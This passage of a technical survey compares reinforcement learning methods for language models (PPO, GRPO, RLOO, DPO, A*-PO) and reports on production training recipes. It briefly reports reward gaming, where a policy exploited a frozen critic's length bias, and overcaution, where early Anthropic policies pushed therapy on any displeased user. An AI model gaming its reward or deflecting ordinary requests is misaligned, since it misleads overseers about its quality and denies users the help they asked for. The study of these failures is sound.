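w_t min(ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t), where w_t = π_prox(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t−1) / μ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t−1)

In the example, ρ_t starts at 1 and the token gets a weight of 1.5, which compensates for how rarely the old policy produced it. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty can also help.

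### When generation and training disagree

Samples can come from the wrong policy even when the weights are up to date. Most systems generate responses with one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and train with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258.

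*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the probabilities that the two programs gave to the same tokens. The average difference was small, but the largest reached 1.0, so one program gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0. A few such tokens can have a large effect because importance weights are ratios of probabilities.

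Faster generation can widen the gap. Quantisation saves time by storing weights with fewer bits, but this changes the output probabilities, so Hu, Yang and colleagues avoid it and prefer speculative decoding.

*QaRL* (2026) corrects the mismatch with the same kind of weight w_t that decoupled PPO uses for old samples. Here, w_t is the training program's probability for the token divided by the generation program's, both calculated with the same model parameters. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this weight, like PPO's own ratio, corrects only the choice of the next token and not the text before it.

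A full correction multiplies the ratios for all the tokens in a response, but the product becomes very noisy. Suppose the log of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over T tokens, the log of the product has a variance of 0.0004 T, and if it is roughly normal, the weighted batch is worth a fraction

exp(−0.0004 T)

of its actual size. For responses of 1,000 tokens, that is 67%. For 10,000 tokens it is 1.8%, so a batch of 512 responses carries about as much information as nine. Small rounding errors that hardly matter in ordinary RLHF can therefore make the exact correction useless in long reasoning.

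Practical corrections allow some bias to reduce noise. Truncated importance sampling caps the weight, while masked importance sampling drops samples whose weight is too extreme. If the training program gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the generation program gave it 0.1, the weight is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. With a limit of 2, truncation reduces the weight to 2 and masking sets it to zero.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) tested such corrections and found that they sometimes only delayed a collapse. It treats the mismatch as an optimisation problem and proposes a learning-rate schedule instead. If that works generally, rounding is only part of the cause, and how training changes the weights also affects how much the two programs' results differ.

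The mismatch can also distort the KL penalty. If a program takes the policy's probabilities from the generation software and the reference model's from the training software, it will measure a divergence even when the two models are identical. With the same standard deviation of 0.02, this false divergence is about half the variance, or 0.0002 nats per token, which adds up to 0.2 nats over 1,000 tokens and 2 nats over 10,000. Recomputing the policy's probabilities with the training software removes this error from the penalty but requires another pass through the policy. The responses still come from a slightly different distribution.

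## Comparison experiments: PPO against methods that drop parts of it

PPO's critic accounts for 44% of the memory in the previous section's example, and generating responses often takes up most of the training time. Researchers have tried removing each of these parts. Few of their experiments measure the distance to π*. Most compare win rates or exam scores, which also depend on the reward model, the judge and the tuning.

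### REINFORCE and RLOO

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argues that PPO guards against problems that rarely arise in RLHF. PPO's critic reduces noise in the gradients, and its clipping limits destructive updates. Both problems are serious for a policy that starts from random weights, but a fine-tuned language model already starts from a good policy and concentrates its probability on a few tokens. In the paper's Llama model, the most probable token typically had about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 of 32,000 tokens had more than 90%. If the gradients already have little variance, reducing it is not worth the bias that a critic introduces.

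The simplest alternative, REINFORCE, treats the whole response as one action and multiplies ∇log π(y | x) by the penalised reward minus a baseline. The baseline can be a running average of past rewards. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) draws k responses to each prompt and uses the others as the baseline for each one:

advantage of yᵢ = R(x, yᵢ) − average of R(x, yⱼ) over the other k − 1 responses

Suppose four draws in the three-response example give A, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2. C's advantage is 2 − 1/3 = 1.67, B's is 0.33, and each A's is −1. The baseline for a response does not depend on that response, so RLOO follows the exact policy gradient on average when the samples are fresh. Its target is still π*.

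Ahmadian and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. For each task and base model, every method that needed a reward model used the same one. GPT-4 compared the outputs with the human-written summaries or, for dialogue, with the responses labellers preferred. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons that each method won. "Vanilla policy gradient" keeps PPO's critic as a baseline but sets λ to 1 and removes clipping and the probability ratio.

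| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

Most of REINFORCE's advantage over PPO appeared before the critic was removed. Replacing the critic with a running average added only 0.3 to 3.0 points, so using a critic purely as a baseline did little harm. The gap more likely comes from λ, because in separate PPO runs the reward fell steadily as λ was lowered from 1 to 0, while removing clipping made almost no difference. RLOO improved the results further, but it also sampled four responses per prompt instead of one, and so used four times as many responses at a given number of steps.

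Clipping was active less than 5% of the time. But there was little to clip, because the team took only two gradient steps per batch and every probability ratio is 1 when the first step begins. Recipes that reuse each batch many times are different, and GRPO collapsed in such runs even with clipping. The finding about λ may also not extend to long responses. In the ByteDance experiments on long reasoning, the policy did clearly worse at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.99.

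Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO runs also appear to have been poor. On dialogue with Llama, PPO's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE and 61 for RLOO with four responses. Such short replies were at a disadvantage because GPT-4 had to choose the more helpful one. The ByteDance team traced a similar shortening to a badly initialised critic. On summaries, Huang and colleagues' PPO model of the same size beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, though with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Unequal tuning of the learning rate does not explain the gap, because Ahmadian and colleagues tried three rates for RLOO and two for PPO but ended up using the same rate for both.

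Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tried to remove the tuning problem by giving seventeen algorithms the same tuning budget. Each got a grid of three learning rates, three KL coefficients and three values of one algorithm-specific setting, for more than 3,500 training runs in total. A 7-billion-parameter judge model compared the resulting 2-billion-parameter models with the supervised model they started from. PPO won 58% of the comparisons on summaries and 59% on dialogue. REINFORCE with a baseline won 69% on both, and GRPO won 75% on summaries and 68% on dialogue. With 200 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so PPO's gap to the other two is fairly clear on summaries and borderline on dialogue.

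An equal tuning budget can still be unfair to a method with more settings. For PPO, the team varied the sampling temperature but not λ, the batch size or the critic's learning rate, which had mattered in earlier experiments. PPO's best summarisation runs sampled at a temperature of 2, which makes a model's output much more random than usual. It would be odd for a PPO run that was working properly to do best at that temperature. The result still shows that REINFORCE is the safer choice for a developer with time for 27 runs and no experience with critics.

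### GRPO's group baseline

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) keeps PPO's clipping but drops the critic. As Çağatan and colleagues set it out, the program samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage:

advantage of yᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

For the draws A, A, B and C, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so GRPO's advantages are −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. These are RLOO's advantages multiplied by 0.90. Within one prompt the two methods differ only in scale, but the scale varies between prompts. Suppose one of 16 attempts passes on a hard problem and eight of 16 pass on an easier one. RLOO gives each passing attempt an advantage of 1 on the hard problem and 0.53 on the easier one. GRPO gives 3.87 and 1, so it weights rare successes much more heavily.

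This division also changes which policy is optimal. GRPO divides the reward by the standard deviation s but applies the KL penalty separately, in the loss. Dividing the reward by s changes the optimum in the same way as multiplying β by s. Since s is 0.24 on the hard problem and 0.5 on the easier one, the hard problem gets about half the effective KL coefficient. Because s also changes as the policy improves, no single β describes the policy that GRPO aims for. This may be one reason *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that the best KL coefficient for GRPO did not follow a simple trend. Çağatan and colleagues set β to zero in most of their reasoning runs, which removes the KL penalty and therefore this problem.

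Several teams have compared PPO and GRPO on reasoning tasks. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Brantley and colleagues trained on competition mathematics, and *TPPO* reports an average over mathematics benchmarks.

| Source | Test | Model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Societies of Thought* | Countdown, reward | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.567 | 0.575 |
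| Brantley and colleagues | MATH500, % | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57.0 | 58.0 |
| Brantley and colleagues | MATH500, % | Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4 | 73.2 |
| *TPPO* | Mathematics overall, % | Llama 3.2 3B | 16.3 | 19.0 |

The methods are practically tied on the first three rows. A difference of one percentage point on MATH500 is only five problems. Brantley and colleagues also gave GRPO only two responses per prompt, the smallest possible group, so larger groups might have helped it. GRPO clearly beats ordinary PPO on the Llama model, but PPO with the redesigned critic from *TPPO* scored 19.9, slightly above GRPO. This suggests that ordinary PPO scored lower because its critic was weak. PPO has also been more stable than GRPO when training agents over many turns.

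*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) argues that critics are unstable because of how people optimise them. Its experiment froze a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics and continued training the policy with the critic's calibrated prediction as the only reward. The policy at first outperformed one trained with PPO on real answers, then lost the gain by exploiting the critic's length bias. Correcting the bias and turning the prediction into a pass-or-fail score stopped this exploitation. A critic can therefore contain a good deal of information about which solutions will succeed, even if PPO often uses it poorly.

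### How DPO avoids the partition function

DPO (direct preference optimisation) removes the critic, the separate reward model and the generation of responses during training. It starts from the formula for π*, rearranged to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain β log Z(x), so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues replaced π* with the policy they were training and fitted it to the comparisons, much as one would fit a reward model. The loss for one comparison is

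−log σ(β log [π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one. The quantity β log (π/π_ref) acts as an implied reward. Each step pushes log π(y_w | x) up and log π(y_l | x) down, with a weight equal to β times the probability that the implied rewards assign to the wrong choice. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little influence. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weight out, the model could degenerate.

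In the three-response example, people prefer C to B 73% of the time because C's reward is one point higher. The loss on many such comparisons is lowest when the implied rewards also differ by one point. At β = 1, this makes C 0.91 times as probable as B, which is the ratio in π*. If comparisons with A are included too, the policy with the lowest loss is π*, and it can be found without computing Z or sampling from the policy.

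A real dataset contains only a few of the many possible responses to each prompt, and its labels are noisy. DPO avoids the errors that a critic and clipping introduce, but it depends on the network generalising correctly from the responses in the dataset to all the others.

### The response that nobody compared

Xu and colleagues constructed a case with three responses to show how this can fail. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The dataset holds a single comparison, in which a labeller preferred the first response to the second. If the policy gives them probabilities a and b, DPO's loss is

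log(1 + (b/a)^β)

This loss reaches its minimum whenever b is zero and a is not, so a policy that gives the first response 10% and the third 90% does as well as one that always gives the first. The RLHF objective rules out the 10%/90% policy because its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. Xu and colleagues also proved that, in general, every policy that exactly solves the RLHF objective for a fitted reward model minimises DPO's loss, but some policies that minimise DPO's loss don't solve the RLHF objective.

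The case shows what the loss permits, but training may not lead there. If the policy consists of three logits, each DPO step raises the preferred response's logit, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged. If the third response starts with a probability close to zero, it stays there. In a neural network, however, the responses share weights, so changing the probability of one can also change the others. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks on eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model for PPO also overrated such responses, but PPO sampled them during training and the KL penalty kept their probability low.

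### The dispute over results

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on Reddit summaries, starting from the same supervised version of GPT-J. At a sampling temperature of zero, which was PPO's best, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. People who compared the two models directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%. The team had hardly tuned DPO's β. For dialogue, they found no PPO model worth comparing; a public one did no better than its base model.

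Xu and colleagues got the opposite result after tuning PPO. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with 28% ties. On CodeContests, where a model could submit ten programs chosen from 1,000, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, DPO solved none, and the supervised model both started from solved 15.2%.

Several of these teams used Anthropic's dialogue data, so their results can be set side by side. In the first three rows, a win means that GPT-4 preferred the model's reply to the one labellers had chosen in the dataset. Spangher and colleagues compared the model's replies with those of the supervised model instead, and their version of DPO collected new responses during training.

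| Source | Model | PPO wins, % | DPO wins, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | 29.2 | 39.0 |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Llama 7B | 32.0 | 61.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 57 | 55 |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma 2B | 59 | 69 |

DPO's result differs by 7 points between the two 7-billion-parameter Llama models, and PPO's differs by 25. Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because the models are different versions and the judge prompts may also differ. Still, the simplest explanation is that DPO is easy to reproduce, while the quality of a PPO run depends heavily on who sets it up. If so, each paper's comparison of the two methods mostly reflects how good its PPO run was.

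Model judges add another distortion, because they tend to reward length. In Ahmadian and colleagues' Llama runs, DPO's replies averaged 104 tokens, more than six times the length of PPO's. In an RLHF experiment by Çağatan and colleagues, clipped RLOO won 18.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with a model as the judge, and their quadratic penalty won 17.1%. Correcting for length reversed the order, with 7.3% for clipped RLOO and 11.3% for the quadratic penalty. But the bias does not always favour DPO. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time with a simple prompt and 54% with a prompt that also asked for concision. People chose DPO's summaries more often than GPT-4 did with either prompt.

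### What fresh samples add

PPO trains a model on its own current responses, whereas ordinary DPO trains it on responses that other models generated earlier. Xu and colleagues examined this difference with a dataset of comparisons labelled for both safety and helpfulness. They started from a Llama 2 7B model that had already been fine-tuned on general instructions. It gave safe responses 55% of the time after DPO and 99.5% after PPO.

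They then fine-tuned the starting model on the dataset's safe responses, so that its output would resemble the responses in the comparisons. This raised DPO's safety rate to 72%. Next, they had the model generate new responses, labelled them with a reward model, trained with DPO and repeated the cycle. After four rounds, 99.9% of responses were safe. A mismatch between the data and the model's own output therefore explains much of DPO's poor result, but not all of it, because the helpfulness score was still −3.0, against 1.7 for PPO.

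It makes sense that fresh samples help, because a policy that changes during training starts to make mistakes that an old dataset doesn't contain. Only comparisons of its current responses can correct them. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice between offline and online training as one of the main differences among DPO's variants.

Methods other than PPO can also train on fresh samples. Spangher and colleagues tested online DPO, which did as well as REINFORCE with a baseline and clearly better than their PPO. They also summarise a study by Ivison and colleagues. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used the same public datasets for both methods and found that PPO did slightly better on several benchmarks. Larger reward models and better data also improved the results. That study searched few hyperparameters, but a small lead for PPO is more plausible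 than a large lead or a loss to DPO.

The programming results are harder to attribute to stale data alone. Iterative DPO, which also trained on the model's own programs, solved only 3.2% of the CodeContests problems. On the APPS problems, it did worse than the supervised model at all three model sizes. PPO received the test results directly as its reward, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. DPO needed pairs of programs, so when the model had failed to solve an APPS problem, the correct program came from the dataset. This again brought in text unlike the model's own.

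DPO's loss also depends only on how the probabilities of the correct and incorrect programs change relative to each other, so it can fall while the correct program becomes less likely, as long as the incorrect one's probability falls proportionally more. This may explain the meaningless code that Xu and colleagues report from the DPO model. That model's drop from 15.2% to zero looks like a failed run, so it is weak evidence of how well carefully tuned DPO could do. PPO did not always beat the supervised model. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it solved 29.4% of the introductory APPS problems, slightly fewer than the supervised model's 30.0%.

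### Estimating the optimal value first

A*-PO, the method of Brantley and colleagues, goes back to the partition function. As an earlier section described, it draws eight responses per problem from the reference model and uses them to estimate β log Z(x), the optimal value. Call the estimate V̂(x). Training then samples one response per problem from the current policy and minimises

[β log (π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − (r(x, y) − V̂(x))]²

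When π = π*, the first term equals r(x, y) − β log Z(x), by the formula for π*. If V̂ is also exact, the loss is zero for every response, regardless of which policy generated it. Finding π* therefore becomes a least-squares regression, with no critic or clipping.

Differentiating the loss shows that A*-PO is closer to REINFORCE than it looks. The gradient step for a response is proportional to

(R(x, y) − V̂(x)) ∇log π(y | x)

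where R is the penalised reward. On fresh samples, this is REINFORCE with the estimated optimal value as the baseline. An error in V̂ then adds noise but no bias, as with any baseline, which helps explain why the team could estimate V̂ at β = 0.5 and train at β = 0.001. Accuracy on MATH500 improved with more reference samples up to about eight and then levelled off.

The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on competition mathematics with four H100 GPUs. The time for A*-PO includes generating the reference samples.

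| Method | Hours | Peak memory, % | KL from reference | MATH500, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.5 | 93 | 0.133 | 74.4 |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 78 | 0.172 | 73.2 |
| A*-PO | 11.0 | 77 | 0.078 | 76.2 |

A*-PO took 46% less time than PPO and used 17% less memory. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it took 36% less time but used only 2% less memory. On this dataset, the paper's headline memory saving of more than 30% matches the comparison with REBEL, which processes two responses at once.

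The experiment is much stronger evidence that A*-PO saves time than that it gets closer to π* than PPO does. A*-PO has higher accuracy at a lower divergence, as one would expect of a policy nearer the frontier, but both differences are small. It solves nine more problems than PPO out of 500, and at β = 0.001 the difference in divergence changes the objective by less than 0.0001 points of reward.

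On longer reasoning, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, A*-PO took 49 hours and PPO took 88. Per attempt, both solved about 21.5% of problems from four competitions. With 32 attempts at each problem, PPO solved at least 55.0% and A*-PO 50.8%, a difference of five problems. PPO may have kept slightly more variety in its answers, but the sample is too small to be sure.

Brantley and colleagues also proved that A*-PO gets close to the optimal expected reward with a manageable number of samples, without a special exploration method. The proof assumes that the policy network can represent π* and that the reference model has some minimum chance of solving every problem. In their experiments, dropping the problems that the reference model failed in all eight samples reduced training time by 28% with no loss of accuracy. PPO could presumably save time the same way.

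### Sampling from the optimal policy at inference

One can also leave the model's weights unchanged and sample from π*, at least approximately, each time a user asks for an answer. Rejection sampling draws from π* exactly but soon needs too many attempts per answer. Methods that steer generation with learned soft values, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, are designed to approximate such a draw with fewer attempts.

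Hwang and colleagues applied this idea to agents built on models whose weights they could not access. They used 15 parallel attempts per task, guided by a small value network. On SciWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.25 with one attempt, 0.62 with the best of 15 and 0.67 with their method. The 15 attempts cost $0.06 per task. The larger GPT-5.1 scored 0.53 with the best of 15, at $0.18 per task. With GPT-4.1-mini, the method cost $0.14 per task on a shopping site and $0.21 on a crafting game.

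A poor value network can lower scores. In the crafting game, GPT-5.1 scored 0.89 with the best of 15 attempts but 0.79 when the value network intervened, probably because the network dropped some attempts that would have succeeded. The team suspects that GPT-5.1's attempts were too similar for the network to learn much from them.

Hwang and colleagues also compared their method with GRPO, using the same 3-billion-parameter model for both. Sampling began to score higher than the GRPO policy at 25 attempts per task, though the GRPO score came from another paper. The comparison favours sampling because the team kept the attempt with the highest true reward. This selection goes beyond drawing from π*, and it requires a reward that is available when the agent is in use.

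Whether training or sampling takes less compute depends on how many answers people need. Sampling fifteen attempts per answer generates 14 more responses than a trained policy would. Huang and colleagues' PPO runs generated a million responses each, and the extra attempts reach that total across about 71,000 answers. Even if generation made up only a quarter of the training compute, sampling would use more compute than training after about 290,000 answers of similar length.

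## Reports from production: who used PPO and what they chose next

Developers of large assistants chose their algorithms while working with far bigger models than most experiments use, and with people judging the results. Four early teams published their PPO settings: Stiennon and colleagues for OpenAI's summariser; Ouyang and colleagues for InstructGPT; Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) for an Anthropic assistant, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*; and Meta's team for its chat models, in *Llama 2*.

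| | Summariser, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Llama 2, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest policy, parameters | 6.7 billion | 175 billion | 52 billion | 70 billion |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.005–0.01 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 | 1–4 | 1 |
| Main addition | Separate critic | Pretraining gradients | New comparisons from trained policies | Rejection sampling first |

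The first three values of β are easier to compare than most because all three teams used scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model without rescaling them. In each project, a one-point lead therefore means a predicted 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. One point of reward offset 20 nats of divergence in the summariser, 50 in InstructGPT and 1,000 in Anthropic's assistant. Llama 2's developers standardised the scores first, for stability and to balance them against the penalty, so their β is on a different scale.

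Stiennon and colleagues chose their learning rates from a little experimentation and a rough extrapolation across model sizes. They were more careful with the reward model, training it with three to ten random seeds and keeping the best. For the final human evaluations, they sampled at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. People therefore judged a narrower policy than the one PPO had optimised, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how close the optimised policy was to π*.

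### InstructGPT and the pretraining gradients

Ouyang and colleagues used human ratings to compare values of β, which few teams have done. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

PPO also made the model worse at tasks unrelated to the reward. The table shows how the 175-billion-parameter models scored with no examples in the prompt. F1 measures overlap with a reference answer and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

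| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO with pretraining gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reading (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, completing a passage (%) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The remedy was the pretraining term in InstructGPT's objective, which added a second gradient to every update. The team used eight pretraining examples for each sampled response, which doubled the training time. A ratio of 32 looked better in preliminary human ratings but would have made training several times as long. The extra gradient recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation. It did little for DROP, where the supervised model had already lost most of the points. Labellers' preferences hardly changed, so the team accepted the longer training to protect abilities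 that the reward did not measure.

A larger KL penalty would have been a simpler fix, but it did not fully restore the benchmark scores. With a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and the original GPT-3 as the reference model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, and the reward fell sharply. The incomplete recovery is surprising because at such a high β the optimal policy is close to GPT-3, which did not have the problem. The objective probably left the policy unconstrained on tasks such as reading tests, because it measures divergence only on the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. The experiment also cannot rule out that PPO stopped short of the optimum.

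The paper reports that, when tuning the two smaller models, the team scanned a tenfold range of learning rates, and without the pretraining gradients every run above about 0.000008 diverged. For the largest model, the team could try only two rates. It also tried five batch sizes from 64 to 1,024 and found 512 best. Minibatches of 32 did slightly better than 64, but the team chose 64 because it used the GPUs more efficiently.

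Training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for a critic. Policies of every size were therefore trained with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model and a critic of that size. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies.

### Anthropic's very small penalty

At β = 0.001, the penalty in Anthropic's runs was almost nothing. The divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the deduction was below 0.1 points. A difference of 0.1 points moves a predicted preference only from 50% to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The main limits on the policy were a clipping range of 0.2, a learning rate 1% of that used in pretraining, and the length of the run.

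More passes over each batch usually made Anthropic's training more stable. Çağatan and colleagues found that more passes made GRPO less stable, but the problems began at around eight passes and Anthropic never used more than four. Some of Anthropic's runs still became unstable, and the team stopped them early. Smaller policies were harder to stabilise, probably because the reward models had been trained on responses from 52-billion-parameter models and were scoring text unlike their training data.

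To watch for over-optimisation, the team split its comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one model for PPO and the other only to monitor the result. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the monitoring model's scores were lower. This check needs no new labels, but it misses any error that both reward models share.

Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The team attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, without changing PPO.

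The addition that Bai and colleagues tested most carefully also concerned data. They used trained policies to collect new comparisons, then retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch. In a controlled test of two runs with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each, crowdworkers preferred the policy whose data included responses from the newer models. This is strong evidence for refreshing the comparisons, and the benefit would presumably extend to other optimisers.

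The reward in these runs rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. An optimal policy would show the same pattern if rewards were normally distributed, as in the bound from Aouad and colleagues. But a less efficient policy can show it too, with a smaller gain at the same KL divergence, so the pattern does not establish that PPO was near the frontier. A rough comparison in the paper suggests that it was not, because the final policies seemed about as helpful as best-of-64 sampling, or better. Best-of-64 diverges from its starting model by only 3.2 nats, so PPO was probably inefficient if it needed tens of nats for a similar result. This evidence is indirect, since people judged the helpfulness and the frontier is defined by the reward model's score.

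### Llama 2 and rejection sampling

Through the fourth version of their RLHF model, Meta's developers used only rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model on the best of K responses it generates. After that, they also ran PPO on the fine-tuned model.

*Llama 2* describes rejection sampling as broader and PPO as deeper. Rejection sampling tries many responses to a prompt, while PPO samples one from a policy that the previous step has already updated. Repeating rejection sampling narrows this difference. If fine-tuning reproduced the selected responses perfectly and the reward model stayed the same, two rounds of best-of-K would equal best-of-K². Four rounds of ten samples would match best-of-10,000, at a KL divergence of 8.2 nats, using 40 samples per prompt.

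The third version learned only from the second version's samples and became worse at writing rhymes. The developers then trained on the best samples from all earlier versions, which they say helped considerably. They also sampled only from the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on its responses, so all sizes shared one compute-intensive round of generation.

Their reward combined a safety model and a helpfulness model. It used the safety score when a prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was low, and the helpfulness score otherwise. They kept the KL penalty partly because it made training more stable. They also used held-out prompts to decide when to stop training, so β was not the only limit on how far the policy moved.

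### The move to DPO and GRPO

These four projects show that PPO can improve models with up to 175 billion parameters. They are much weaker evidence that PPO was the best choice, because none of them compared it with another training algorithm using the same starting model, data and compute. Meta used two algorithms, but applied one after the other.

PPO was hard to reproduce outside the large companies. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to build open versions of the RLHF pipeline when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023. People also needed until about autumn to find suitable data and settings for DPO, and then models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 made it popular.

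Meta switched from PPO to DPO for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the developers tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. This is the most direct assessment of PPO from a production team, and the team had already used PPO on a 70-billion-parameter model. But the paper does not describe the PPO runs, so readers cannot tell how much the developers tuned them.

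Llama 3's version of DPO was also closer to PPO than the basic method is. In each round, the developers mainly used the latest comparisons, collected with the best models from earlier rounds. The training data therefore resembled the policy's own output, a similarity that had helped DPO in experiments by Xu and colleagues. The developers set β to 0.1 and left formatting tokens out of the loss. They also tried to keep preferred responses from becoming less probable, a known weakness of DPO's loss. Lambert shows this happening in a training run with a 1-billion-parameter model.

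Rewards that a program can check brought reinforcement learning back. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, an open model released in 2024, with DPO on preferences and then with PPO on tasks with checkable answers. This division makes sense because a checker can score any number of new responses without human labels, whereas DPO would first need those scores turned into preference pairs.

DeepSeek instead dropped the critic with GRPO, which it introduced in the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper. The method became particularly popular for reasoning. Lambert attributes the appeal of such methods to simpler advantage estimates and the memory saved by not using a value network. He also points out that DeepSeek's version adds the KL penalty to the loss, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward. An earlier section showed that this can change the target, depending on how the KL divergence is estimated.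 Developers who switched from PPO to GRPO therefore often changed the objective along with the algorithm, and if the model improved, they couldn't tell from that alone which change had helped.

The leading closed laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not disclose which algorithm they use to train their current flagship models. Even for the original ChatGPT, Lambert writes only that it was "largely known" to use a variant of PPO. The move away from PPO is therefore documented among developers who publish their training recipes, but outsiders cannot tell how far it extends to the closed laboratories.

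### Training without a KL term

Many reasoning recipes go further than Anthropic did and set β to zero. This removes the reference model and saves a pass through it for every response. It also removes the KL penalty from the objective, so training aims only to maximize reward.

As β shrinks, the optimal policy concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. At Anthropic's β of 0.001, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds by about 10⁴³⁴, which outweighs almost any difference between the initial probabilities of two short responses. Concentrating on the highest reward is riskier with a learned reward model than with a checker that accepts only correct answers. With a checker, many different responses can also share the highest reward.

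When responses tie in this way, a very small β and a β of zero give different optima. At a very small β, π* still keeps the correct responses in the reference model's proportions, as in Dymetman's example. At exactly zero, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, including one that repeats a single answer. Without a unique π*, a policy's shortfall in reward is still defined, but its distance from the optimal policy is not. The starting model and the path of training determine which optimal policy the trained model approaches.

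Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.6. For a very small β, π* splits its probability 75% to 25% between the correct answers. The idealised rounds from the theory section approach the same split, even though they penalise only the distance from the previous policy. Both correct answers always have the same advantage, so each round multiplies their probabilities by the same factor.

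Ordinary gradient ascent on three logits behaves differently, because it raises the logit of the more common correct answer faster. When the policy is right 99% of the time, it gives the first correct answer 95% of the time and the second 4%. The updates alone cause this loss of variety, since the gradients are exact and both correct answers earn the same reward.

This policy is still fairly close to the reference model, diverging from it by 1.02 nats, compared with 0.86 for the closest policy with the same success rate and 2.30 for a policy that always gives the rarer correct answer. Experiments on real models gave similar results. Lambert's *Lecture 10* summarises work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions with a low KL divergence from the original model. How much the models forgot correlated closely with this divergence, with an R²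 of 0.96. Based on an ablation, they attributed the effect to training on the model's own samples.

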